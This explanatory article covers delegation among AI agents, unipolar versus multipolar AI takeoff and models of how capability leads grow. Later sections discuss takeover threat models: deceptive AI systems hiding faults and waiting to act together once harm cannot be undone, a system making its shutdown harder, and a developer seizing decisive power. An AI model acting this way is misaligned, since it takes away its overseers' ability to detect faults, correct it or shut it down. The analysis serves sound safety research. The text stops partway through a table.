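# Delegation among AI agents when many AI systems develop at different rates

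## Background: AI agents, principals and AI takeoff

Delegation among AI agents means that one AI system hands another a task and the authority that goes with it. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through messages or through tools, such as a browser or a payment service. The subject draws on computer science, economics, and AI safety research on how many powerful systems interact when their developers advance at different speeds.

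Suppose Ruth has to leave her flat and tells her AI assistant to arrange the move. Ruth is the principal, the party on whose behalf an agent acts. She is also the delegator, the party that hands over a task, and the assistant is the delegatee, the party that takes it on. The assistant assigns one agent to collect quotes from removal firms and another to move the electricity contract. An agent that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results is an orchestrator. If the quote-collecting agent asks a further agent to check each firm's insurance, they form a delegation chain from Ruth to an agent she has never heard of.

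The removal firm also has an agent, which negotiates the price and then takes instructions from Ruth's assistant about boxes and stairs. This makes it a delegatee of Ruth's assistant, but it acts for the firm, which is its principal. Owen, two floors up, is moving out on the same morning, and his assistant is trying to book the same lift. These agents may not be equally good. Owen may pay for a newer model than Ruth does, and the removal firm may still run one from two years ago.

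Such gaps would matter far more during an AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The usual explanation for how this could happen is a feedback loop in which AI systems do a growing share of AI research, producing better systems that do the next round of research faster. People who expect a takeoff disagree about how long it would last and whether it would be unipolar, with one system or developer holding decisive power, or multipolar, with several holding power and none able to override the others. Developers in a multipolar takeoff may progress at different rates, and a six-month lead would give a developer a much larger advantage if systems improve severalfold in that time than if they improve slowly.

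### One human or many, one AI system or many

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classify delegation by how many human stakeholders hand over the work and how many AI systems take it on. A "single" stakeholder can be a person, or an institution united enough for an AI system to treat it as one stakeholder. AI systems count as separate if each exchanges a lot of information internally and comparatively little with the others.

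A human delegating to a single AI system faces much the same difficulty as a manager delegating to an employee. Critch and Krueger give the example of a chief executive, Alice, who delegates to Bob. She has to understand what Bob can do (comprehension) and explain what she wants (instruction). If either fails, she needs a way to stop him (control), such as revoking his access to the building.

When one person uses several AI systems, each can work properly while the group does not. Ruth's electricity agent might end her contract on Friday because nobody told it that the van comes on Saturday. At a larger scale, Critch and Krueger worry that systems could coordinate badly and so use too much energy or produce pollution, or coordinate unexpectedly well and bargain collectively with states or powerful corporations. They advise against treating the group as one big agent, because that hides the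 work of dividing up responsibilities and deciding how much freedom each system gets. They suggest modelling the group as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which each system observes only part of the situation and chooses its own actions, and all systems share a single reward.

When many humans share one AI system, they disagree about both what they want and what the facts are. A committee that oversees a powerful system has to decide whether shutting it down requires everyone's consent or whether any one member can do it. The committee also needs to be able to talk privately, because a member who suspects a problem may hesitate to propose a shutdown if the system could learn of the proposal and make shutdown harder.

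In the setting of many humans and many systems, there is also no shared reward. Ruth would like to know how the removal firm's pricing agent arrives at its quotes, and the firm has good reasons not to show her. Critch and Krueger ask more generally how one stakeholder can understand a system that another owns without violating the owner's privacy. As a historical warning, they cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attribute to the trading algorithms of competing firms.

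Delegation from one human to one AI system easily turns into delegation involving many of each. Once a single human can delegate effectively to a single powerful system, outsiders have reason to seek a share of the control, and the creators may disagree over how to use it. The creators can also earn money by selling copies, while rival groups try to reproduce what they have seen. Critch and Krueger call this the multiplicity thesis. It implies that a breakthrough with one human and one system can produce the many-to-many setting almost at once, with products whose designers never accounted for how they would interact. In the Future of Life Institute's 2020 interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch argued that a company cannot sell a powerful system until it can get the system to do what customers want, and that it will release the system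 as soon as it solves that problem.

That argument is about incentives and does not settle how well people would cope. Critch and Krueger also describe an optimistic view, in which institutions sort out the interactions afterwards by ordinary means. For example, the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came only 14 years after the discovery of the damage. They do not claim to know which view is right, and they argue for early work on the many-to-many setting as a precaution.

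### Why delegation and not only alignment

Most technical work on the safety of advanced AI uses the concept of alignment, the degree to which an agent's preferences match those of its principal. In a survey of research areas, Critch describes the usual aim as getting an AI system to do what a person or institution wants, and distinguishes systems that try to do this from systems that succeed. For example, Ruth's AI assistant may try to do what she wants and still book the wrong day.

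The word works well for one human and one system. With several of either, Critch and Krueger find it unclear. A system that serves three people who disagree cannot match all of their preferences. And "aligned" could describe a group of systems in which each one serves its own stakeholder, or a group whose combined effect is what the stakeholders want. Delegation carries over more easily, because one can ask who handed what to whom in every setting, and go on asking as the numbers grow. (Whether aligning each agent would be enough to make the whole safe is a separate dispute.)

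Critch gave another reason in the Future of Life Institute interview, which is that people and machines delegate repeatedly. In his example, Microsoft receives 10,000 customer emails a day and pays OpenAI to summarise them so that Microsoft's developers can decide what to fix. The customers are responsible for what they ask, OpenAI for the summaries and Microsoft for the product, but nobody is responsible for the whole. Critch hoped to define one step of delegation so well that an economy made of such steps would stay safe.

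This hope is demanding, as Critch's own arithmetic shows. If an operation involving AI happens a million times and must never lead to a certain outcome, then being even 55 per cent sure of avoiding that outcome throughout requires being, on average, about 99.99994 per cent sure of each operation, since 0.9999994 to the power of one million is roughly 0.55. The calculation assumes that the operations are independent, which would not be true of copies of one model that share a flaw.

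Critch and Krueger consider humans delegating to AI systems. When agents also delegate to other agents, the number of humans and the number of AI systems do not fully describe the situation. Ruth spoke to only one assistant, but delegation among agents had put her in the many-to-many setting by the afternoon.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Its best-known example applies to the quarrel over the lift. Ruth's assistant and Owen's must each tell the building's booking system, at the same time, how long they need the lift. Each move takes two hours, but an assistant can either ask for two hours or pad its request to four.

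The numbers below are payoffs: they measure how well the morning goes for each principal, with Ruth's given first.

| | Owen's agent asks for two hours | Owen's agent asks for four hours |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth's agent asks for two hours** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ruth's agent asks for four hours** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both households ask for two hours, both are out by early afternoon. If only one pads its booking, that household has the lift for longer than it needs, while the other pays for a van that waits at the kerb. If both pad their bookings, the bookings run into the evening, the lift is idle for half the booked time, and both households pay overtime.

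A strategy is a rule for what a player will do in every situation the game can produce. Here each player chooses once, between asking honestly and padding, so each has two strategies. If Ruth's assistant pads, she gets 5 instead of 3 when Owen's assistant asks for two hours, and 1 instead of 0 when it asks for four. Padding is better either way, and the same holds for Owen's assistant, so both pad and each household gets 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. It is the only one in the table, because either side could gain 2 by padding from 3, 3, and the honest side could gain 1 by padding from 5, 0.

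An outcome is Pareto-optimal when nobody can be made better off without making somebody worse off. The equilibrium is not Pareto-optimal, because both households prefer 3, 3. The other three outcomes are, including the two in which one household gets everything, so Pareto-optimality doesn't guarantee fairness. Total welfare, the sum of the payoffs, ranks the outcomes: 6 when both households are honest, 5 when one pads, and 2 when both do. Adding payoffs assumes that a point is worth the same to Ruth as to Owen, which neither equilibrium nor Pareto-optimality requires.

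Both assistants reach the worst total in the table because each serves its own principal faithfully, and better agents playing the same game would reach it too.

Changing the rules of the game can change the outcome. Suppose the building deducts *f* points for a padded request. Padding against an honest neighbour then brings 5 − *f*, and any deduction above 2 makes honesty the better choice whatever the neighbour does. Repeating the game can also encourage honesty. Suppose that after each meeting the two assistants meet again with probability *p*, and that each is honest until the other pads once, then pads for ever. Staying honest has an expected value of 3/(1 − *p*). Padding now is worth 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*), since 5 comes once and 1 every time after that. Honesty is at least as good when *p* is ½ or more. Padding every time is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, so repetition makes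 cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. It also requires agents to recognise each other and remember past meetings, which an agent deleted after one job cannot do.

### Groups of agents in 2026

Very large groups of agents already work together, at least inside a single company. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a proof, found by an internal model, that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow allow a fluid that starts out smooth to reach unbounded speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof involved on the order of 10,000 concurrent agents.

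OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could message one another. It assigned some groups to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations always have smooth solutions and others to prove that they do not. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, on fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems, gave them that solution, and used its Codex software to share each group's most useful ideas with the others. The agents reached an answer about 88 hours after the first launch. By then, those working on Navier–Stokes had sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that make up a language model's text.

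All of these figures are OpenAI's own. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that some mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but very hard to learn from. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* later described a Cambridge-led study which found that the computer-checked version of the proof did not match the written one, though this problem is probably not fatal.

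In the terms above, this run had one stakeholder and many systems. OpenAI was the principal, its staff and Codex shared the orchestrator's work, and the agents all ran on versions of the same model. The run is therefore good evidence that thousands of near-copies can pursue one goal together, but it provides very little evidence about agents of unequal ability that answer to rival firms.

It is also unclear that the job needed 10,000 agents. According to the online publication Understanding AI, Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, said that 1,000 might have done nearly as well, and he gave the multi-agent method less than 10 per cent of the credit. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 support this view, since the largest gain came from going from one agent to ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had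 longer. However, researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley found that teams beat single agents on certain benchmarks even when the single agent had ample time, and that the single agent failed one task altogether.

If large groups of agents mostly add speed, they still affect takeoff, because faster research brings the next model sooner. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, uses a number from economics, λ, that measures how well a task divides among workers. In the standard economic model, output per day grows as the number of workers raised to the power λ, so when λ = 1, twice the workers do twice the work. Understanding AI reports his estimate for groups of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as 0.5 to 0.7, about what economists find for human teams. At those values, a hundred times as many agents would work 10 to 25 times as fast. AI research also has to wait for experiments to finish, and Brown doesn't expect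 it to speed up a hundredfold any time soon, though he doesn't rule out a threefold speed-up.

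## One leading AI system or many

If AI agents made AI research three times faster, whichever developer had those agents would benefit first. That developer might then widen its lead or stay a few weeks ahead, depending on how growth works and how much rivals can copy.

### What makes a world unipolar

A world is unipolar when one AI system, or one developer with the systems it controls, can get its way against everyone else combined. If no party, including any state, can do this, the world is multipolar. If a developer can no longer stop its own system, the power belongs to the system.

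In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory, such as taxation. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would qualify. A singleton can contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal state does. It can also form without conquest, for instance if all advanced societies come to share the same values.

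Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* added the term "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA), which means a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo points out that the holder of such an advantage might be too cautious or too ethical to try to dominate the world, or might try and fail. States could also create a singleton by treaty even if none of them had a decisive advantage.

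Whether the world is unipolar or multipolar depends on who can override whom, which people often confuse with the number of developers or running agents. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run had about 10,000 agents and one developer. If that developer had a decisive advantage, the world would be unipolar however many agents it ran. If one developer instead sold its model to fifty governments, which ran it on their own hardware under their own instructions, the world might be multipolar because the developer could not override its customers. This leaves open whether fifty copies of one model would act independently. Five rival developers are not five independent powers if they are in a country whose government can shut down any of them.

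### How growth turns a small lead into a large one

Let *x* be a developer's capability, on a scale where 2 means twice as capable as 1. The leader starts at 1 and the laggard at 0.9, and we assume for now that neither learns from the other.

If each developer's progress is proportional to its capability, so that d*x*/d*t* = *x*, capability grows exponentially. A leader that starts at 1 and a laggard that starts at 0.9 reach e^*t* and 0.9e^*t* after time *t*, so the ratio between them stays at 1.11.

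Now suppose that better systems also raise the percentage rate at which capability grows. The simplest version is d*x*/d*t* = *x*², and a developer that starts at *x*₀ then reaches 1/(1/*x*₀ − *t*). At time *t*, the leader has 1/(1 − *t*) and the laggard has 1/(1.11 − *t*). At *t* = 0.9, the leader has 10 and the laggard has 4.7. At *t* = 0.99, the leader has 100 and the laggard has 8.3.

The laggard follows the leader's curve and reaches every level of capability 0.11 units of time later. Because the curve gets steeper, the gap in capability grows even though the delay stays the same. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, associates slow takeoff with linear or exponential growth and fast takeoff with self-accelerating growth like this, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

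Taken literally, the formula gives the leader infinite capability at *t* = 1, when the laggard has only 9. Shortages of chips and energy, and experiments that can't be sped up, would slow the leader's growth well before that. Whether there is one leading system or many depends on how far the leader gets before its growth slows.

A leader far more capable than any single laggard may still not be able to override several of them acting together. If capabilities added up, three laggards with a capability of 4.7 each could outweigh a leader at 10, but it would take thirteen laggards at 8.3 to outweigh a leader at 100. Capabilities probably don't add so neatly, and the laggards would have to agree to act together, but the number needed gives a rough sense of when a lead becomes decisive.

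Both equations assume that the two developers follow the same law of growth. If their growth rates differ, the gap between them widens even when growth is exponential. In November 2026, *Leading AI companies*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, reported that spending on computing was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Three more years at those rates would multiply Anthropic's spending relative to OpenAI's by about 2.4. Spending is an input, though, and the gain in capability could be much smaller.

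### Copying, leaks, trade and chips

Real laggards learn from leaders. They read papers, hire staff, steal secrets and study the leader's products. To put this into the model, let the laggard's capability be *y* and add a term *k*(*x* − *y*) to its growth, so that it copies faster when there is more to copy. Subtracting one equation from the other shows how the gap changes:

d(*x* − *y*)/d*t* = (*x* − *y*)(*x* + *y* − *k*)

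The gap shrinks as long as the two capabilities add up to less than *k*, and widens once they add up to more. With *k* = 5, copying makes an enormous difference for a while:

| Leader | Laggard without copying | Laggard with copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 8.3 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 8.9 | about 610 |

The same copying would bring the ratio ever closer to 1 under exponential growth, but it only delays the separation under self-accelerating growth, because *k* stays fixed while everything else speeds up. The size of the lead therefore depends heavily on whether leaks and imitation speed up along with research. One reader of Kokotajlo's review suggested that they might not, since spying and leaking are largely social activities. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure that it would help enough.

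Selling access to an AI system can widen or narrow its developer's lead. A developer that sells access to its best system earns money to build the next one, while a developer that keeps its system to itself may fall behind rivals that sell theirs. But customers can also learn from the systems they pay to use, for example through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes a widespread belief that Chinese developers have made much of their progress this way, which several of them deny. It also reports that Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation.

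Limits on chips matter most when they affect some developers more than others. A shortage that slows every developer equally tends to flatten growth and keep the field close together, while one that affects only the laggard widens the gap. If the laggard grows exponentially at four-fifths of the leader's rate, the initial ratio of 1.11 becomes 3 by the time the leader has grown 148-fold. Tom's Hardware reports that tighter American rules on renting computing power to Chinese firms have allegedly delayed releases by Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models. It estimates that these rules, together with barriers to distillation, could widen a lag of three to six months to nine months. This forecast is a trade publication's guess, but the mechanism is plausible.

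### The case for a single winner

Bostrom argues that a breakthrough could produce a single winner, because an agency that gains a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop others from catching up, particularly in the technologies on which its security depends. He also sees a long historical trend from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies, and thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. The trend is weaker evidence for a takeoff than the breakthrough argument, because it could continue for centuries through treaties.

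According to the wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, expects a single project to suddenly have much more advanced AI than the rest of the world combined, before AI has changed the world very much. The usual reply comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who also thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but expects AI to transform the world first. In that case, the leader's rivals would have systems nearly as good as its own and a lot of money to improve them.

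Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) argues that a single winner could emerge even in a soft takeoff. The argument and a later restatement of it rely on an analogy with the Industrial Revolution, when a technological lead of 30 years was plausibly enough to dominate everyone else. If takeoff resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times as fast, the necessary lead shrinks to between 0.3 and 3 years, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

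He later found a mistake in this. A lead in ideas is different from a lead in time, which shrinks when everyone speeds up. A company with 30 secret ideas is three years ahead if its industry finds 10 ideas a year, but less than four months ahead if the industry speeds up to 100.

A company that made all its own progress would avoid this problem, since its store of secrets would grow as fast as everything else, as in the equations without copying. But if it makes only a tenth of the discoveries it uses and takes the rest from public sources, its lead in time shrinks sharply. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

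Kokotajlo didn't give up the idea of a single winner altogether. In his review, he estimates that a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. It might gain control of a government without a war, through lobbying and political campaigns that its AI systems made far more effective. Christiano, whom Kokotajlo quotes, accepts that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubts that a smaller entity such as a company could do the same.

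### The case for many

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that an economy run on AI would grow faster than today's, but he disputes that one AI system would outgrow everything else. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* quotes him framing the question as how quickly a single system improves at many kinds of task compared with everyone else combined. A system that doubles every month does not take over if the companies around it also double every month.

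Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services. Some services design chips and others write or test software, and together they improve the whole collection. In this picture, no single agent improves itself, so none can overtake the others through its own intelligence explosion. The arrangement depends on delegation, because each service has to hand work to others.

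Others add a political argument, which Kokotajlo paraphrases and then disputes. They argue that trade and theft spread new technology among many projects, some of which are always only slightly behind the leader, and that coalitions form against whichever project is ahead.

The best reply to Hanson is that his argument depends on how much of the world's progress happens inside the leading developer. If the leader accounts for 1 per cent, the rest of the world sets the pace, but if it accounts for 30 per cent, it can withhold a substantial part of the progress that everybody else would otherwise draw on. A related objection to Drexler's picture is that AI can be spread over thousands of agents while one party decides who benefits. OpenAI's agents on the Navier–Stokes problem divided up the work and shared their most useful ideas much as a collection of services would, but only inside one company.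 The coalition argument holds only if the laggards notice the danger while they are still strong enough together, and the calculation with three and thirteen laggards suggests that this period could be short. In the model, the leader goes from 10 to 100 in a tenth of the time it took to go from 1 to 10.

I don't think any of these replies is decisive. The disagreement depends mostly on what share of progress leaders can keep private and how much AI research accelerates itself.

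### Whether AI research accelerates itself

CeSIA describes two feedback loops from a 2023 report by Tom Davidson on takeoff and computing power. In one, useful AI attracts investment, which buys more computing power and produces more useful AI. In the other, AI systems take over more of the work of improving algorithms and chips. The second loop can run quickly when the improvements are in software, because they don't require building a factory first.

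A feedback loop can be too weak to accelerate growth. Suppose the number of AI researchers a developer can run is proportional to *x*, and their combined speed is proportional to *x* to the power λ, where λ measures how well work divides among agents. Suppose also that improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which divides the speed of progress by *x* to the power β. The growth rate is then proportional to *x* to the power λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if β is greater.

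Ord estimated λ at 0.5 to 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if ideas never got harder to find, growth would then accelerate less than under d*x*/d*t* = *x*², which requires λ − β = 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0, a laggard that starts at 0.9 is at 31 when the leader reaches 100, compared with 8.3 in the earlier example. This calculation counts only the number of researchers. Growth could be faster if better systems also have better ideas, or a good deal slower if experiments are the bottleneck.

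Measurements up to late 2026 do not show strong acceleration. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google contradict the best-known forecasts of a fast takeoff. He looks at the length of task that OpenAI's systems complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a person would need. Between June and October, this length grew much more slowly than those forecasts implied. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee.

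This is decent evidence against a takeoff already being well under way, but weaker evidence about the shape of the curve. An index point doesn't correspond to a fixed change in research speed, so a straight line on the index could reflect exponential growth or something else. Self-accelerating growth also looks mild early on. In the model with *x*² and no copying, halfway through the time to the explosion, the leader is at 2 and the laggard at 1.6, and the ratio between them has risen only from 1.11 to 1.22.

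### How long leads last

The leading released model changes often. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen more models took the lead between then and June 2026, and held it for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest of these later leads, at 98 days.

These figures are for individual models. Developers stay in the lead for longer because their new models often overtake their own earlier ones. For example, o1 displaced OpenAI's own o1-mini, which had led for 96 days, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the score as a change at the top, and some of the increases are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. For both reasons, seven weeks understates how secure a leading developer's position is.

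The leading systems are still close together. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 169 points each and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 166. At 14 points a year, three points is about eleven weeks of progress. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also shows small differences in ratings from a site where people vote between two models' answers. In March 2026, the top four developers were within 22 points of one another. On the chess rating scale that the site uses, a 22-point lead means winning about 53 per cent of the time.

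Open-weight models are further behind. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run them and nobody can recall them, which favors multipolarity. Epoch AI estimated that they lagged closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. The four-month estimate uses a lenient test, which counts an open model as caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. Requiring the open model to score higher gives a lag of six months.

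Even this estimate of the lag may be too short, since open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed developers do not always release their best systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a larger lag in cybersecurity. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

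The gap between countries is wider than the gap between the leading American companies. Every model to reach the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have been between four and fourteen months behind, with an average of seven.

On these figures, nobody has a decisive strategic advantage, and today's AI industry is clearly multipolar, but this doesn't show that takeoff will be multipolar too. At the present rate of progress, a rival that is seven weeks behind is about two index points behind. If progress became ten times as fast and the rival stayed seven weeks behind, the gap would be about 19 points, roughly the distance between o1 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released sixteen months apart. Kokotajlo's correction is a reason to expect the seven weeks to shrink as well, provided that the leader still depends on discoveries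 that everyone can use. If the leader's own agents made most of the discoveries, and it stopped publishing them and stopped selling access to its best systems, it would keep its seven-week lead. Outsiders might not see the gap, because the index covers only models with enough public test results.

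## Whether the many systems are alike

Fifty governments that run the same AI model may still be independent powers, but all their systems could have the same flaw. The number of independent powers is therefore a separate question from how much their AI systems differ.

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed sorting takeoff scenarios by how alike their AI systems are. In a homogeneous takeoff, the systems in use are much alike, for instance because most of them are copies of one model. In a heterogeneous takeoff, developers train their systems in very different ways and get different results. Hubinger cared most about whether all the systems are about equally well aligned, or some are well aligned and others aren't. Either kind of takeoff can be fast or slow, and unipolar or multipolar.

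| | Systems alike | Systems different |
|---|---|---|
| **Unipolar** | One developer that nobody can stop runs a million copies of a single model | One developer that nobody can stop runs many systems, which it trained in different ways |
| **Multipolar** | Fifty governments run copies of one model, each for its own ends | Several rival powers train their own systems, with different data and methods |

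One of Hubinger's early critics doubted that the top-right cell made sense, and Hubinger answered that a single organisation could produce many dissimilar systems. Developers already do this on a small scale, though none has decisive power. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis of insurance for AI, they keep several families of models that fail in different ways, such as fast lightweight models and slower reasoning models.

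Hubinger himself expected a fairly homogeneous takeoff, and thought that it could well be slow and multipolar.

### Five reasons to expect likeness

Training an advanced model takes far more computing power than running it. A developer that has just finished training one therefore has enough computing power to run many copies, and would waste money by training a new model from scratch for every job. Hubinger expected this to hold even in Drexler's world of many specialised services, because developers would make most new services by fine-tuning an existing model, which takes comparatively little extra training. This argument has held up well inside a single company. OpenAI's 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem all ran on versions of one model.

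If training a competing system is very expensive, most organisations will buy access to an existing one, and this has largely happened. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* repeats an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have 80 per cent of the market. But Hubinger pictured a single first advanced system that others would license, whereas these three developers' best systems are nearly level. Most firms that build applications also keep a backup with a second provider.

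Some organisations will compete anyway, such as a state that does not want to depend on another state's AI. Hubinger expected them to copy the leader's method closely, because a failed training run costs so much that the safest choice is whatever has already worked. A commenter compared this with the British, German and Japanese fighter aircraft of the Second World War, which had different strengths but were all metal monoplanes with propellers. Another commenter pointed to the Manhattan Project, which developed two designs of atomic bomb at once because nobody knew which would work better. Developers keep most of their training methods secret, so outsiders cannot easily check how closely rivals follow one another. If Chinese developers have relied on distillation as much as many people believe, they have also copied some of the behaviour of other developers' models, because distillation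 trains one model on another's outputs.

AI systems may also pass on their characteristics when they help to build their successors. Hubinger argued that a system competent at alignment work should produce a second system with similar alignment, and that developers who don't use AI for this work will probably reuse their old techniques. Something similar happens with knowledge. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned larger models on answers from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. Large models trained this way correctly answered about 42 per cent of the questions that the small model got right and the large model got wrong even after training on correct answers. They attribute this to knowledge passed on by the small model. Whether alignment carries over in the same way is unknown. Even if it does, each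 developer's systems would resemble their own predecessors, so two developers whose systems differed at the start could go on differing.

Hubinger's last reason is that by the time training is cheap enough for smaller and more reckless groups to build an equivalent of the first advanced system, the best systems will be so far ahead that these groups' systems will pose little danger. The figures for 2026 support this less than they support his other reasons. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, though a lag of months would matter more in a fast takeoff. A reckless group can fine-tune an open-weight model instead of waiting until it can train a strong model itself.

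### Alike in what respect?

The economic arguments make it likely that systems will share algorithms and large parts of their training. Hubinger's claims about alignment also require that systems built in the same way end up equally aligned.

The same critic who asked about the top-right cell rejected this step. This critic expected developers to share algorithms but to fine-tune on very different data, and thought that alignment would depend a good deal on the fine-tuning. A model that a removal firm has fine-tuned to win contracts might mislead customers, for example, while the same model fine-tuned to compare quotes might not. The critic recommended never calling a takeoff homogeneous without adding in what respect: algorithms, data or alignment. (The critic did expect alignment to be similar across systems, but because people would work to make all of them safe.)

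Hubinger replied that fine-tuning matters less as systems become more general. Once a model can do every task its users need, fine-tuning or a well-written prompt only selects the task. The model will pursue the same goal in every task, whether that goal is to do what its users ask or something else it has learned.

The critic asked whether this was true of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, and if not, what would change. Hubinger answered that future systems would be fairly coherent mesa-optimisers, though he said he was quite uncertain. A mesa-optimiser is a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, which may differ from the one its developers intended. If future systems are instead loose collections of habits, more training could easily change some habits and leave others, and copies of one model could come to differ in how aligned they are.

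Another objection is that a second developer might copy the leader's system but skimp on the safety work, especially if that work adds nothing to everyday performance. Hubinger thought that anyone building an AI system would want it aligned, and that copying the existing alignment method would be the easiest and least risky way to achieve this. That is plausible for a cautious company with a reputation to protect, but less so for someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model because the original refuses to do something.

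### What would follow from likeness in alignment

Hubinger drew four consequences from a homogeneous takeoff, one of which is that aligned and misaligned systems would rarely exist at the same time. If all systems have about the same alignment, nearly all of them would be loyal or nearly none would. The contest people often imagine, in which humans with loyal AI systems fight a coalition of disloyal ones and lose, is therefore unlikely.

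He also expected very similar systems to coordinate easily, which would make disasters from failed bargaining less likely. The critic answered that humans are built alike too and still go to war. Even identical agents can have indexical preferences, which are preferences about *me* or *my user*. Ruth's and Owen's assistants could run on the same model and each would still want the lift for its own principal, so the payoffs in their prisoner's dilemma would not change.

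Hubinger accepted that aligned agents would take on their users' conflicts. He most feared bargaining between humans with aligned AI on one side and a misaligned AI on the other, which would not arise if the systems were alike. He expected fewer extreme threats when both sides represent people. Another commenter noted that similar agents might find it easier to verify facts about each other, which would make their threats more believable as well as their promises.

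A third consequence is that people would get few warnings of deception. A lone deceptive system that expects to be replaced by one with different goals may act before it is strong enough to succeed, and get caught. If the replacement would have the same goals, the system has less reason to hurry. Many similar deceptive systems could wait and act together once nobody could undo the damage.

The critic listed five ways in which people might get a warning:

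- The systems are too incompetent to count as aligned or misaligned, and do something bad that shows what more capable versions would do.
- They attempt a deceptive plan and bungle it.
- They try a plan that will probably fail, because a new system is about to replace them.
- A human demonstrates that they are misaligned.
- Another AI system demonstrates it.

The critic thought that likeness clearly removes only the warning from another AI system, and that the other warnings would disappear only if the systems' joint ability to deceive jumped suddenly from almost nothing to complete success. Hubinger thought that likeness also made bungled and desperate plans rarer. A commenter who sided with him gave the example of a ship's crew planning a mutiny. The sailors' discontent can grow gradually, and the captain may still hear nothing until they are strong enough to win.

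Part of this dispute was about what counts as a warning. Hubinger counted only real harm from a deployed system, while the critic also counted discoveries in a laboratory. The critic later estimated the probability of various warnings, assuming no sudden jump in ability and that nobody had solved the problem by the time systems were capable of each kind of harm. The estimates were 90 per cent for deception on the level of an ordinary crime, such as an AI system running a Ponzi scheme, 60 per cent for major damage, and 20 per cent for a failed attempt to take over the world.

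The last consequence is that the alignment of the first advanced system becomes critical, because later systems will probably share its faults. The critic replied that people who discover a fault can correct it in the next system, so alignment could change from one system to the next. Hubinger doubted that people would make the correction, because organisations often copy methods with known safety problems and a deceptive system could hide its fault until correction was impossible. Both agree that an unnoticed fault is likely to spread, but they disagree about how long a serious one would go unnoticed.

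### Mistakes that models share

Researchers have since measured how similar language models are, mostly by comparing their mistakes. Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so agreement on wrong answers is better evidence of similarity.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two large sets of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

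| | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
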